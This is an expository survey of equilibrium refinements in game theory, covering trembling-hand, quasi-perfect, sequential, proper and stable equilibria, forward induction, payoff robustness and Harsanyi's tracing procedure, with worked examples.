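Ann and Bob need a task done, and both get 1 if it is done correctly and 0 otherwise. They vote in secret on which of them should do it. If they agree, that person does it. If both vote for themselves, a coin toss decides, and the person chosen cannot tell whether the choice was made by vote or by coin toss. If each votes for the other, somebody else does the task and always does it correctly.

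Let a be the probability that Ann makes a mistake if the task falls to her, and b the same for Bob. Ann's expected payoff is:

| | Bob votes for Ann | Bob votes for himself |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann votes for herself** | 1 − a | 1 − (a + b)/2 |
| **Ann votes for Bob** | 1 | 1 − b |

If a is at least as large as b, Ann does at least as well by voting for Bob in the right-hand column and strictly better in the left-hand one, where Bob votes for her. Bob does so with positive probability, if only by mistake, so Ann votes for Bob. If b is at least as large as a, Bob votes for Ann for the same reason. At least one of these conditions holds in any perturbed game, so in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium at least one player votes for the other with certainty.

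That vote is weakly dominated by voting for oneself and then doing the task correctly. A player gets 1 with either vote if the other player votes for them. If the other player votes for themselves, a player who does the same brings about a coin toss, which halves the risk of the other's mistake. Under quasi-perfection Ann assumes she will make no mistake later, so the right-hand column gives her 1 − b/2 for voting for herself and 1 − b for voting for Bob. Bob reasons the same way, so both vote for themselves. The two concepts have no equilibrium in common in this game.

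Mertens sided with quasi-perfection, which Blume and Meier quote him as calling "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". He also objected to the claim that perfect equilibria, unlike sequential ones, avoid dominated strategies. Kohlberg and Mertens had made this claim in a paper, and Harsanyi and Selten repeated it in their 1988 book. Mertens wrote that all four, himself included, should have known better.

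The objection to extensive-form perfection is strongest if trembles represent a player's slight doubt about what others will do, because players need not doubt their own intentions in the same way. In the voting game, Ann and Bob must also agree on which of them is more likely to tremble, and the rules of the game don't specify this.

Quasi-perfection has its own drawback if people really do make mistakes. Ann votes for herself because she trusts herself more than Bob to do the task, and Bob votes for himself because he trusts himself more than Ann, but they cannot both be right. If Ann knows that she makes mistakes twice as often as Bob, she does better to vote for him. The strategy that dominates this vote is not available to her because it requires doing the task without error.

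### Own mistakes, but far rarer ones

Blume and Meier agree with Mertens about the hand-over game but disagree with van Damme about the Out/In tree. They argue that if mistakes are possible at all, a player has no reason to risk one later when the best payoff is available at once. They propose perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for their own future mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than the mistakes of others.

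In the construction, each agent supposes that the other players tremble with probabilities η and that its own player's other agents tremble with probabilities ξ. Blume and Meier first hold η fixed and let ξ shrink to zero, then let η shrink to zero. For each fixed η and ξ, the agents play an ordinary finite game with slightly altered payoffs, so an equilibrium exists. The limits exist for the same reason as in Selten's proof.

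The order of the limits settles both trees. Out is worth 1 and In is worth 1 − ξ, so the player chooses Out. Keeping the decision is worth 1 − ξ and handing it over is worth 1 − η, and since ξ becomes far smaller than η, the player keeps it. The games of this section then come out as follows:

| What trembles | Ann and Bob's game | Out or In | Keep or hand over | Voting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
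| **Whole plans** | Ann may stop or continue | Either | Keep | Both vote for themselves |
| **Single moves** | Ann continues | Out | Either | At least one votes for the other |
| **Only the opponents' moves** | Ann continues | Either | Keep | Both vote for themselves |
| **Opponents' moves, and far more rarely one's own** | Ann continues | Out | Keep | Both vote for themselves |

Blume and Meier prove that every finite game with perfect recall has a perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium, and that no strategy in such an equilibrium is weakly dominated in the normal form or the agent normal form. The concept refines quasi-perfection but cannot also refine extensive-form perfection, because some games have no equilibrium that satisfies both.

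The players' beliefs about trembles are still incompatible, because each player is certain of being less likely to tremble than the other. Blume and Meier treat this as a modelling choice that could be useful elsewhere. For example, members of an ethnic group or agents of one organisation might consider one another's lapses as unlikely as their own, and outsiders' lapses much more likely. Blume and Meier say they do not mean to change the practice of applied game theory.

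### Sequential equilibrium: trembles that shape only beliefs

Kreps and Wilson use trembles for a smaller job. Their solution consists of a list of behaviour strategies together with a system of beliefs. At each information set, the beliefs give the probability of each point that the player cannot tell apart. The pair is a sequential equilibrium if it satisfies two conditions:

- *Sequential rationality.* At every information set, reached or not, the player's strategy from there on is the best available, given the beliefs and the other players' strategies.
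- *Consistency.* Some sequence of completely mixed strategies converges to the equilibrium strategies, and the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives along that sequence converge to the equilibrium beliefs.

In a sequential equilibrium, trembles determine what players may believe at points they never expected to reach, but they do not enter the payoffs that the players compare. In the Out/In tree, In followed by G is a sequential equilibrium because both routes give a payoff of exactly 1. Handing the decision to a second player who picks the good option is also a sequential equilibrium. Sequential equilibria can therefore use weakly dominated strategies.

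Kreps and Wilson also proved an equivalent definition of sequential equilibrium, restated by Pimienta and Shen, that shows how close their concept is to Selten's. Selten's definition holds the payoffs fixed while the trembles vanish, whereas sequential equilibrium lets the payoffs change slightly along the sequence too, as long as those changes also vanish. In the Out/In tree, a 1 per cent chance of slipping to B reduces the value of In to 0.99. Raising the payoff of G from 1 to 1.02 increases that value to about 1.01. Smaller slips need smaller rises, and in the limit the payoffs are those of the original game.

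### Doubts about consistency

Sequential rationality is easy to defend, but the consistency condition has drawn more criticism. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2025) collects some of the complaints. Kreps and Wilson were themselves dissatisfied with the condition, Kreps later thought it hid many problems, and Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein called it a rather opaque technical assumption.

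*Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) shows that a player with consistent beliefs cannot always explain them by a single conjecture about the opponents' strategies, contrary to what Kreps and Wilson had claimed in the original justification.

For example, suppose that an alarm calls a supervisor whenever at least one of two guards has failed to lock a door, and that the guards are supposed never to fail. If each fails independently one time in a hundred, the probability that only the first has failed is 0.0099, the same as for only the second, and the probability that both have failed is 0.0001. As failures become rarer, the supervisor's belief after an alarm approaches one half for each guard alone and zero for both, so that belief is consistent. But no single conjecture about the guards produces it, because if each guard has a fixed positive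 chance of failing, both sometimes fail together, and if one never fails, the supervisor cannot suspect that guard.

This result is awkward if beliefs are theories about what the opponents are doing. It is less awkward if beliefs only record which of several very unlikely accidents is least unlikely, since a double failure is far less likely than a single one. Kreps and Ramey also found a conflict between the idea of a single conjecture and sequential rationality. A supervisor who explains the alarm by a new conjecture about the guards has no obvious reason to expect them to follow the equilibrium strategies afterwards.

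### Checking one move at a time

Verifying sequential rationality directly means comparing each player's strategy with every alternative plan from every information set onwards. Cao and Dang prove that a much smaller check is enough. If the beliefs are consistent, a profile is a sequential equilibrium exactly when no player uses a choice that is worse than another at the same information set, with everything else held fixed, including that player's own later moves. They call this condition local sequential rationality. For a player with twenty successive decisions, each between two options, the check takes one comparison at each decision.

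The local check has to cover information sets that nobody reaches. In a version of the Out/In tree where G gives 2, the plan (Out, B) gives 1, and changing a single move doesn't raise that payoff. Switching only to In gives 0, because B follows, and switching only to G has no effect, because the player has gone Out. Changing both moves gives 2. The plan fails the check at the second information set, because G would beat B by 2 to 0 if the player had reached it. Once G is in place, In beats Out by 2 to 1.

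The proof works backwards in the same way. At a player's last decisions, a best single choice is a best plan. At an earlier decision, the best plan is the best single choice followed by later play already shown to be optimal. Perfect recall and consistency justify this step, because they make a player's beliefs at a later information set follow from the beliefs at the earlier one and the moves in between. If beliefs could change arbitrarily from one decision to the next, choices that each looked best at the time could form a bad plan.

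When the trembles are zero and beliefs are consistent, it makes no difference whether a player optimises over single moves or whole plans. When trembles are present, as in Selten's definition, a player who expects to slip at the second move of the Out/In tree avoids making the first. Cao and Dang also use the local check to construct the sequence of completely mixed strategies that Kreps and Wilson required for consistency but did not explain how to find.

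### When the concepts agree

Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential, and so is every extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Lawrence Blume and William Zame proved in 1994 that, in generic games, every sequential equilibrium is also extensive-form perfect. Pimienta and Shen proved the same for quasi-perfect equilibria, a result that John Hillas and colleagues had reached earlier by a different method.

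For a fixed game tree, the possible payoffs form a space with one dimension for each player's payoff at each ending. Pimienta and Shen prove that the three concepts agree for "generic" payoffs, meaning all those outside a closed subset of lower dimension, which is like a few lines drawn on a sheet of paper. Payoffs drawn at random from a smooth distribution would fall in that subset with probability zero. Because the subset is closed, any game outside it stays outside after a sufficiently small change in payoffs.

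The proof starts by comparing two kinds of limit. A quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of ε-quasi-perfect profiles of the game itself, while a sequential equilibrium is a limit of ε-quasi-perfect profiles of games with slightly different payoffs. The two sets of equilibria can differ only at payoffs where the set of ε-quasi-perfect profiles changes abruptly. A finite number of polynomial equations and inequalities describes the whole construction, so these abrupt changes can occur only on a closed, lower-dimensional set of payoffs.

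The Out/In tree shows what happens at such a point. Let x be the payoff from Out. If x is 0.999, the player goes In once the chance of slipping to B falls below one in a thousand, so In followed by G is the only equilibrium under all three concepts. If x is 1.001, all three give Out. They disagree only when x is exactly 1, where extensive-form perfection requires Out and the other two allow either choice. The hand-over game also depends on an exact tie, between one player picking a good option and the other player picking it.

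The theorem therefore does not cover games with exact ties between different endings, which are common in the games people analyse. A chess player gets the same point for every checkmate. Voters who care only about the result get the same payoff from every pattern of votes that elects the same candidate. So the equilibrium in which three supporters of candidate A all vote for B is sequential but not perfect. In Mertens's game, Ann and Bob care only that somebody does the task properly. Giving them a tiny preference over who does it would remove the tie, but the game would then describe people with different preferences.

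Whole-plan trembles and single-move trembles can select different equilibria even when no payoffs tie. Pimienta and Shen note that, for generic payoffs, every extensive-form perfect equilibrium is also normal-form perfect. The converse fails even for generic payoffs. In Ann and Bob's game, the equilibrium in which Ann stops and Bob plans to quit is still normal-form perfect, and still not subgame perfect, if the payoff at every ending changes by as much as 0.1.

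## How likely each mistake is: proper and stable equilibria

Because Selten's definition accepts any sequence of vanishing trembles, a disastrous mistake can be as likely as a trivial one. Roger Myerson showed in 1978 that, as a result, adding strategies that nobody has any reason to use can make an equilibrium perfect. His example, as Dán's lecture gives it, is:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
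| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **Bottom** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Suppose first that Bottom and Right don't exist. Then (Top, Left) is the only perfect equilibrium. (Middle, Centre) is a Nash equilibrium too, but any chance that the column player picks Left by mistake makes Top better than Middle.

Adding Bottom and Right makes (Middle, Centre) perfect, even though Middle weakly dominates Bottom and Centre weakly dominates Right. If the column player means to choose Centre but slips to Left with probability ℓ and to Right with probability r, the row player expects ℓ − 9r from Top and −7r from Middle. Middle is better than Top whenever r is more than half of ℓ. Dán uses equal trembles. When both are 0.01, Top is worth −0.08, Middle −0.07 and Bottom about −7, so Middle is the row player's best reply. By symmetry, Centre is the column player's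 best reply, and both remain best replies as the trembles shrink together.

These trembles are hard to believe. A slip from Centre to Right lowers the column player's payoff by about 7, and a slip to Left lowers it by about 0.01, but Middle is justified only if the slip to Right happens at least half as often as the slip to Left.

Adding a strictly dominated strategy can also bring back an empty threat. Lecture notes from KTH (2013), a technical university in Stockholm, add a "dumb" strategy to an entry game, in which the entrant comes in but botches the entry. This strategy is strictly dominated because it gives the entrant −4 whatever the incumbent does, while staying out gives it 1. After a botched entry, the incumbent gets 1 from fighting and 0 from accommodating. After a normal entry, it gets 0 from fighting and 2 from accommodating. If the entrant's mistakes are botched entries more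 than twice as often as normal ones, the incumbent prefers to fight, and the equilibrium in which the threat keeps the entrant out is perfect.

### Proper equilibrium

Myerson's remedy assumes that players take more care to avoid mistakes that cost them more. A completely mixed profile σ is ε-proper if, for every player i and every two pure strategies a and b,

uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ) implies σᵢ(a) ≤ ε σᵢ(b).

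A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. In an ε-perfect profile, every strategy that is not a best reply has a probability of at most ε, but a worse strategy can be more likely than a better one. In an ε-proper profile, a worse strategy is at most ε times as likely as a better one. With ε at 0.01, the second-best strategy has a probability of at most 1 per cent, and the third-best at most 0.01 per cent.

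In Myerson's matrix, properness eliminates (Middle, Centre). Close to that equilibrium, Right is worth about −7 to the column player and Left about 0, so r is at most εℓ. The row player's gain from choosing Top instead of Middle is ℓ − 2r, which is at least ℓ(1 − 2ε) and therefore positive if ε is below one half. Middle is then not a best reply, so its probability is at most ε, which contradicts the assumption that it is close to 1. (Bottom, Right) is not perfect, because it uses weakly dominated strategies, so only (Top, Left) is proper. The same reasoning rules out the incumbent's threat (KTH 2015). Botched entry is a worse mistake for the entrant than normal entry, so the incumbent has to treat normal entry as far more likely, and it accommodates.

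Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and the proof again uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For a given ε, we can give each of a player's pure strategies the weight εᵏ, where k is the number of that player's strategies with strictly higher expected payoffs against the other players, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The resulting mixed strategy satisfies the condition above, so at least one such strategy always exists, and any mixture of two such strategies also satisfies the condition. If we also require a tiny minimum probability for every pure strategy, Kakutani's theorem gives an ε-proper profile. As ε goes to 0, a convergent sequence of these profiles converges to a proper equilibrium.

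Properness also helps a player prepare for an opponent's errors. Suppose Ann hides a coin heads up or tails up. Bob can guess which, winning the coin if he is right, or grab it and win for certain. He grabs it in every equilibrium, so how Ann hides it makes no difference to the outcome. Always hiding it heads up is perfect, because Bob might be more likely to guess tails by mistake. But if Ann mostly chose heads, guessing heads would be Bob's smaller mistake, properness would make it the more likely one, and Ann would do better with tails. In the only proper equilibrium, she chooses heads and tails equally often. Van Damme reports that every two-player zero-sum game has essentially one proper equilibrium, which players can find by cautiously exploiting the opponent's mistakes.

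Properness has a weakness: it ignores how much worse one mistake is than another. A mistake that lowers a player's payoff by 1.001 must be vanishingly rare compared with one that lowers it by 1, just as if it lowered it by 1,000. People's errors are unlikely to follow payoffs that closely. The result in Myerson's matrix doesn't depend on this, because the two mistakes there lower the payoff by 0.01 and 7, but results in other games may.

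### From the table back to the tree

Van Damme proved in 1984 that properness recovers much of what Selten thought was lost in going from the game tree to the normal form. A proper equilibrium of a normal form leads to quasi-perfect play in every tree with that normal form, meaning that players allow for their opponents' mistakes but not for their own future ones.

Suppose that in an ε-proper profile, choice c at some information set is worth less to the player than choice b. The player can then improve any complete plan that reaches this set and picks c, by picking b there instead and continuing as well as possible. The improvement is strict because the opponents' trembles give the set a positive probability, so the old plan is at most ε times as likely as the new one. Since there are finitely many plans, the total probability of c becomes negligible compared with that of b as ε goes to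 zero, and in the limit the player never chooses c.

In the game where Ann can stop or continue and later share or spoil, the equilibrium (Stop, Quit) was normal-form perfect because Ann chose "continue, then spoil" by mistake ten times as often as "continue, then share". Bob sometimes goes on by mistake, and then sharing gives Ann 3 while spoiling gives her −1. Spoiling is therefore the worse mistake, and properness requires "continue, then spoil" to be much rarer than "continue, then share". Bob's best reply is then to go on, so (Stop, Quit) is not proper.

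George Mailath and colleagues proved a converse in 1997. A sequence of completely mixed strategies leads to a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree with a given normal form exactly when its limit is a proper equilibrium that the sequence supports. The sequence must be the same for all the trees. John Hillas found a profile that is quasi-perfect in every tree with its normal form, using trembles that differ from tree to tree, but is not proper.

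The computer scientist Peter Bro Miltersen calls proper equilibria "the mother of all refinements", according to Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, proves that finding a proper equilibrium in a game tree is as hard, in complexity terms, as finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Surviving every pattern of mistakes

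Theorists can avoid judging which mistakes are plausible by requiring an equilibrium to survive all of them. Strictly perfect equilibria, which go back to Okada's *On stability of perfect equilibrium points* (1981), meet this requirement. Aliprantis and Topolyan, in *Continuity and Equilibrium Stability*, describe them as stable against every sequence of vanishing trembles, not just one.

(Top, Left) in Myerson's matrix is strictly perfect because each player would lose by leaving it, even if the other makes small mistakes. Many games, including Selten's horse, have no strictly perfect equilibrium. In the horse, player 3's plan depends on which mistakes are more likely, so no single plan works for all trembles.

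Van Damme has a simpler example, in which Ann can take a safe payoff of 2 or play a round with Bob that gives her at most 1:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Play Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Play Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Ann takes the safe payoff, so Bob moves only if she trembles and plays Top or Bottom by mistake. His best plan is Right if she trembles to Top more often and Left if she trembles to Bottom more often. No plan of Bob's is therefore best against every pattern of trembles, even though the outcome of the game is clear.

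Kohlberg and Mertens concluded in 1986 that the solution of a game should be a set of equilibria. They call a closed set of equilibria stable if every perturbed game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set inside it has this property. In Ann and Bob's game, the two equilibria in which Ann takes the safe payoff and Bob plans either Left or Right with certainty form a stable set. The perturbed game has an equilibrium close to the one with Left if Ann slips more often to Bottom, and close to the one with Right if she slips more often to Top. Ann takes 2 in both, so the set still predicts a single outcome.

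Kohlberg and Mertens were not satisfied with this definition. The stable set leaves out the only subgame perfect equilibrium, in which Bob plans Left and Right with equal probability. A three-player game by Faruk Gul shows that the omission can change the outcome. Player 3 can take a payoff of 2 or start a round in which all three players choose a or b. If everyone makes the same choice, players 1 and 2 each get 3 and player 3 gets 0. If players 1 and 2 differ, they each get 1 and player 3 gets 5. If they agree with each other but not with player 3, they each get 0 and player 3 gets 1.

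In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, everybody chooses a and b with equal probability, and player 3 starts the round because it gives player 3 2.75 on average. But if players 1 and 2 both plan a, or both plan b, player 3 can get at most 1 from the round and takes the 2 instead. Suppose player 3 starts the round only by mistake, and then chooses a with probability α. Players 1 and 2 are content to plan a if α is more than ⅓, and to plan b if α is less than ⅔. At least one of these is true for every α, so at least one of the two equilibria survives any tremble. Together they form a stable set, and player 3 never starts the round in either.

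Mertens repaired the definition in 1989 and 1991 with a topological condition. The equilibria close to the set must cover the possible trembles in a way that no continuous deformation can undo. In Gul's game the pair of equilibria fails this condition, but the subgame perfect equilibrium meets it. Every game has a set that is stable in Mertens's sense, and every such set is connected and contains a proper equilibrium.

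### Forward induction

Trembling-hand perfection treats an unexpected move as an accident, but the move may have been deliberate. In a game that van Damme adapts from Kohlberg, Ann can take a safe payoff of 2, which leaves Bob with 0, or join him for an evening out. If she joins him, each chooses the film or the concert without knowing the other's choice. Ann prefers the film and Bob the concert, but both would rather go together than apart.

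| | Bob picks the film | Bob picks the concert |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann takes the safe payoff** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Ann joins and picks the film** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann joins and picks the concert** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium Ann takes the safe payoff, and both plan to pick the concert if she joins. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, perfect and proper. If Bob picks the concert, Ann gets 1 if she joins and picks the concert, and 0 if she joins and picks the film. Joining and picking the concert is therefore the mistake that hurts her less, so Bob may suppose that it is far more likely.

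But joining and picking the concert can never give Ann more than 1, and she could have had 2 for certain. If she joins on purpose, she must be planning to see the film. Bob should therefore pick the film too, and then Ann gets 3 by joining. This is called forward induction, which means interpreting a player's past moves, whenever possible, as part of a sensible plan for the whole game.

Kohlberg and Mertens derived the same answer from backward induction by adding a redundant strategy. After turning down the safe payoff, Ann can now choose a lottery that gives her the safe payoff with probability ¾ and sends her to the film with probability ¼. She could already do this by tossing coins. The lottery is worth 2.25 to her if Bob picks the film and 1.5 if he picks the concert. Picking the concert would give her 0 or 1 respectively, so she never does it. Bob then picks the film, and Ann goes to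 the film with him for a payoff of 3. Anyone who accepts backward induction and thinks that redundant strategies should make no difference therefore has to reject the safe equilibrium.

Bob's inference does not follow in Selten's framework, where a separate agent decides whether Ann joins. That agent's move reveals nothing about what her other agent will do later, and taking the safe payoff is sensible. The inference is convincing if Ann rarely slips and often thinks strategically, but weak if most people who join do so by accident.

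### Why mistakes should be independent

Under Selten's assumptions, players can learn nothing about future mistakes from past ones, even after nineteen fights in the chain store game. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern warned in 1944 that backward induction relies on a very strong assumption of persistent rationality. The economist Ken Binmore argues that real thinking departs from perfect rationality in systematic ways, so one error would help predict the next.

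A three-move game that van Damme takes from Reny's work shows the difficulty. There is one dollar on the table. Ann can take it, which leaves Bob with nothing. If she leaves it, the sum doubles and Bob can take two dollars. If he leaves them, Ann can either take four dollars or leave them, in which case each player gets three. By backward induction, Ann would take the four dollars at the end, so Bob would take the two, so Ann takes the one dollar immediately.

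If Ann leaves the first dollar by an isolated slip, she will take the four dollars at her next turn, so Bob should take his two. If she tends to leave money, Bob does better to leave his two as well, provided he thinks she will leave money again with probability above ⅔. Van Damme shows that under Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements, the solution must include a strategy in which Bob leaves the two dollars a quarter of the time. Leaving the first dollar is then worth ¼ × 4 = 1 to Ann, the same as taking it. The solution therefore cannot assume that Bob still believes Ann is rational after she leaves the first dollar.

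Giving up independence has a drawback, however. The obvious way to make one mistake evidence of another is to let whole plans tremble, and this made (Stop, Quit) acceptable in the game where Ann shares or spoils.

Trembles can also be treated as beliefs, so that no one has to make mistakes. *Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements* characterises perfect and proper equilibria through players who hold a ranked list of beliefs and consult a lower one only when the higher ones leave a tie. The incumbent is then sure that the entrant will stay out, but still considers what would be best if it entered. This approach leaves open what the lower beliefs should be and whether all players should share them. Jinushi shows that in games where no path has more than two decisions, players who avoid a class of dominated strategies that Okada defined in 1991 reach a perfect equilibrium even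 if they don't share beliefs about future errors.

### Doubts about payoffs instead of mistakes

An unexpected move may also mean that the payoffs in the model are wrong. In *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (1987 working paper, published in a journal in 1988), Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine ask whether an analyst who is almost sure of the payoffs can still rule out an equilibrium. They consider games in which chance first picks one of several versions of the original game, with the same tree but different payoffs. Players may have private information about which version they are in. An equilibrium is robust if it is a limit of equilibria of such games in which every player has a unique best reply, as the probability of the original version goes to 1 and the payoffs in the other versions stay bounded.

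Reputation models of the chain store game add more towns while holding the players' doubts fixed, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues study a fixed game as the doubts shrink to zero.

In Fudenberg and colleagues' most permissive case, a player can know more about an opponent's payoffs than the opponent does. In the entry game, suppose that with some probability ε, however small, the entrant gains 1 from entering whatever the incumbent does, and the incumbent gets 1 from fighting and −1 from accommodating. Only the entrant knows when this is so. When payoffs are the usual ones, the entrant stays out because it expects a fight. If the entrant enters, the incumbent concludes that fighting is profitable this time and fights. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that under this kind of uncertainty about payoffs every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is robust, so none of the refinements can rule one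 out.

The result is less damaging than it sounds, because it depends on the entrant knowing the incumbent's profits better than the incumbent does. If each player may have private information only about their own payoffs, and this information is independent across players, the incumbent learns nothing about itself from the entry and accommodates. But (Stop, Quit) survives even under these restrictions. Suppose there is one chance in a million that Ann likes spoiling more than anything else. An ordinary Ann stops, so if Ann continues, Bob infers that she is a spoiler and quits. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, under these restrictions, the robust equilibria in pure strategies are exactly those that are normal-form perfect in games with payoffs arbitrarily close to the original ones. Some of these use weakly dominated strategies. For example, if each of the three supporters of candidate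 A got a tiny pleasure from unanimity, voting for B would be the best reply to two votes for B.

A third variant allows players' payoffs to be correlated, for example because the players went to the same school. The players then behave as if their trembles were correlated. As a result, a plan that is worthwhile only when two other players err together can be robust, even though independent trembles would eliminate it.

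Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) applied the same doubts to arguments that rely on rationality alone. The players can justify deleting weakly dominated strategies once, and only strictly dominated ones after that. This is enough for the entry game, because the first round deletes the incumbent's plan to fight, which makes staying out strictly worse than entering. But it does not establish forward induction. The first round deletes Ann's plan to join and pick the concert, but for Bob the concert is then only weakly dominated by the film, because the two are equally good if Ann takes the safe payoff. Both of Bob's choices therefore remain, and so does the equilibrium in which Ann plays safe.

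Smaller and more ordinary doubts about payoffs give backward induction more support. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) adds a small, independent random shock to each player's payoff at every ending, in games without hidden moves or ties. If no player moves twice along any path, only the backward induction strategies survive as the shocks vanish. If a player can move twice, some equilibria that are not subgame perfect survive, but they all lead to the backward induction outcome.

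In Fudenberg and colleagues' approach, a taste for spoiling affects both Ann's first decision and her last, so continuing warns Bob that she may spoil at the end. Under independent shocks, if Bob nearly always quits, an Ann who continues most likely has an unusual payoff from stopping or from Bob's quitting, and neither indicates whether she would share. Which equilibria an analyst can reject therefore depends on whether odd preferences are more likely to affect a player's decisions together or to change individual payoffs independently. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe also find that shocks with the same distribution at every ending cannot justify forward induction.

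## The tracing procedure: from prior beliefs to an equilibrium

Doubts about mistakes or payoffs can only rule equilibria out, and many games still have several sound ones left. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice:

| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses A** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Ann chooses B** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A player who deviates alone from (A, A) loses 1, and a player who deviates alone from (B, B) loses 7, so both equilibria survive any small mistakes. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability ⅞. This equilibrium is also perfect, because it gives every choice a positive probability.

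Harsanyi published the tracing procedure in 1975 to select one equilibrium in such games. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over each player's strategies. Harsanyi assumed that all the other players hold the same prior about a given player, because they derive it from the game in the same way. Ann's belief about Bob can still differ from Bob's belief about Ann. In their 1988 theory, Harsanyi and Selten specified where the prior comes from, but the procedure works with any prior.

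### The game at time t

Let p be the prior and let t be a number between 0 and 1. In the game at time t, player i's payoff from a list of strategies s is

vᵢ(t, s) = (1 − t) uᵢ(sᵢ, p₋ᵢ) + t uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The first term is the payoff against the prior, and the second is the payoff against the other players' actual strategies. At t = 0 only the prior matters, so each player solves a decision problem that doesn't depend on what the others do. At t = 1 the prior has no weight and the players play the original game. The linear tracing procedure follows the Nash equilibria of these games as t goes from 0 to 1.

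With two players, Ann chooses as if Bob would follow the prior with probability 1 − t and his current strategy with probability t. With more players, these probabilities apply to whole lists of the opponents' strategies. Suppose the prior has Bob and Carol both voting yes, but both now plan to vote no. At t = ½, Ann gives probability ½ to two yes votes, ½ to two no votes, and zero to a split. Herings and van den Elzen (1998), in *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure*, point out that such beliefs can be correlated, whereas Selten's trembles are always independent.

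### Ann gives way before Bob does

If a player expects the other to choose A with probability P, then A is worth 9P and B is worth 8P + 7(1 − P) = 7 + P. A is the better choice only if P is greater than ⅞.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob will choose A with probability 0.95, and Bob believes that Ann will choose A with probability 0.5. At t = 0, Ann's expected payoff is 8.55 from A and 7.95 from B, so she chooses A. Bob's is 4.5 from A and 7.5 from B, so he chooses B.

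As t rises, Ann gives more weight to Bob's actual choice, B. Her probability that he chooses A is 0.95(1 − t), which falls to 0.875 at t = 1 − 0.875/0.95, or about 0.079. Bob gives more weight to Ann's choice of A, so his probability that she chooses A is 0.5(1 − t) + t = 0.5 + 0.5t, which would reach 0.875 only at t = 0.75. Ann therefore switches to B long before Bob would switch to A.

| t | Ann's probability that Bob chooses A | Ann chooses | Bob's probability that Ann chooses A | Bob chooses |
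|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | A | 0.500 | B |
| 0.05 | 0.903 | A | 0.525 | B |
| 0.10 | 0.855 | B | 0.450 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | B | 0.250 | B |
| 1 | 0 | B | 0 | B |

At the switch, Ann is indifferent between A and B. The path passes through all her mixtures, from pure A to pure B, while t stays at 0.079. From then on both players choose B, and each becomes surer that the other will. The path ends at (B, B), where they get 7 each, although they would get 9 each at (A, A).

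The path depends only on the difference between a player's payoffs from A and from B, given what the other player chooses, so the high payoff at (A, A) does not by itself affect it. Subtracting 8 from a player's payoffs whenever the other chooses A leaves these differences unchanged, and the game then pays each player 1 for matching on A, 7 for matching on B, and 0 for a mismatch. The path would also be the same if (A, A) paid 109 and choosing B against A paid 108.

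The procedure works the same way when players prefer different equilibria. Herings and Peeters (2001), in *A differentiable homotopy to compute Nash equilibria of n-person games*, work through a game from Harsanyi and Selten's book in which two players want to match. Matching on the first option gives them 2 and 1, matching on the second gives them 1 and 4, and a mismatch gives both 0. Player 1 initially expects player 2 to choose the first option with probability ⅔, and player 2 expects player 1 to choose it with probability ½. Each starts with the option they prefer. Player 1 switches at t = ½, before player 2 would have switched at t = 0.6, so both end up choosing the second option and player 2 gets 4.

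### Why there is a path, and usually only one

Best replies can jump, so it isn't obvious that the equilibria at different values of t form a connected path. Herings (2000), in *Two simple proofs of the feasibility of the linear tracing procedure*, gave the first direct proofs that at least one path always leads from t = 0 to t = 1. He repeats one of them in *Universally Stable Adjustment Processes* (2000). That proof uses a theorem Browder published in 1960. The theorem concerns a continuous rule that turns each list of strategies into another list and varies continuously with t. Browder proved that the lists the rule leaves unchanged include a connected set stretching from t = 0 to t = 1.

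To get a continuous rule, Herings has each player choose the strategy that maximises the payoff at time t minus the squared distance from the player's current strategy. This penalty gives every player a single best choice, which changes continuously. A player at an inferior strategy still moves, because a small step of size ε towards a better one raises the payoff in proportion to ε and the penalty only in proportion to ε². The lists of strategies that the rule leaves unchanged are therefore exactly the equilibria of the game at time t. Finitely many polynomial inequalities describe these equilibria, and in any such set a path joins any two points of the same connected piece.

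Uniqueness holds for almost all games, as Harsanyi found in 1975. Herings and Peeters prove it by describing the whole set of equilibria for all values of t. For almost every combination of payoffs and prior, this set consists of finitely many curves and closed loops. The curves may have kinks, but exactly one choice comes into use or drops out at each kink, so only two stretches of curve meet there and the curves never branch.

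Each curve has two ends, which can lie only at t = 0 or t = 1. Each player normally has just one best reply to the prior, so only one curve starts at t = 0, and it must end at t = 1. Every other curve joins two equilibria of the real game, which is why almost all games have an odd number of equilibria. The game with A and B has three equilibria. One curve leads from the prior to (B, B). Another starts from (A, A) at t = 1, runs back to t = 0.75, then turns and returns to t = 1 at the equilibrium in which both players choose A with probability ⅞.

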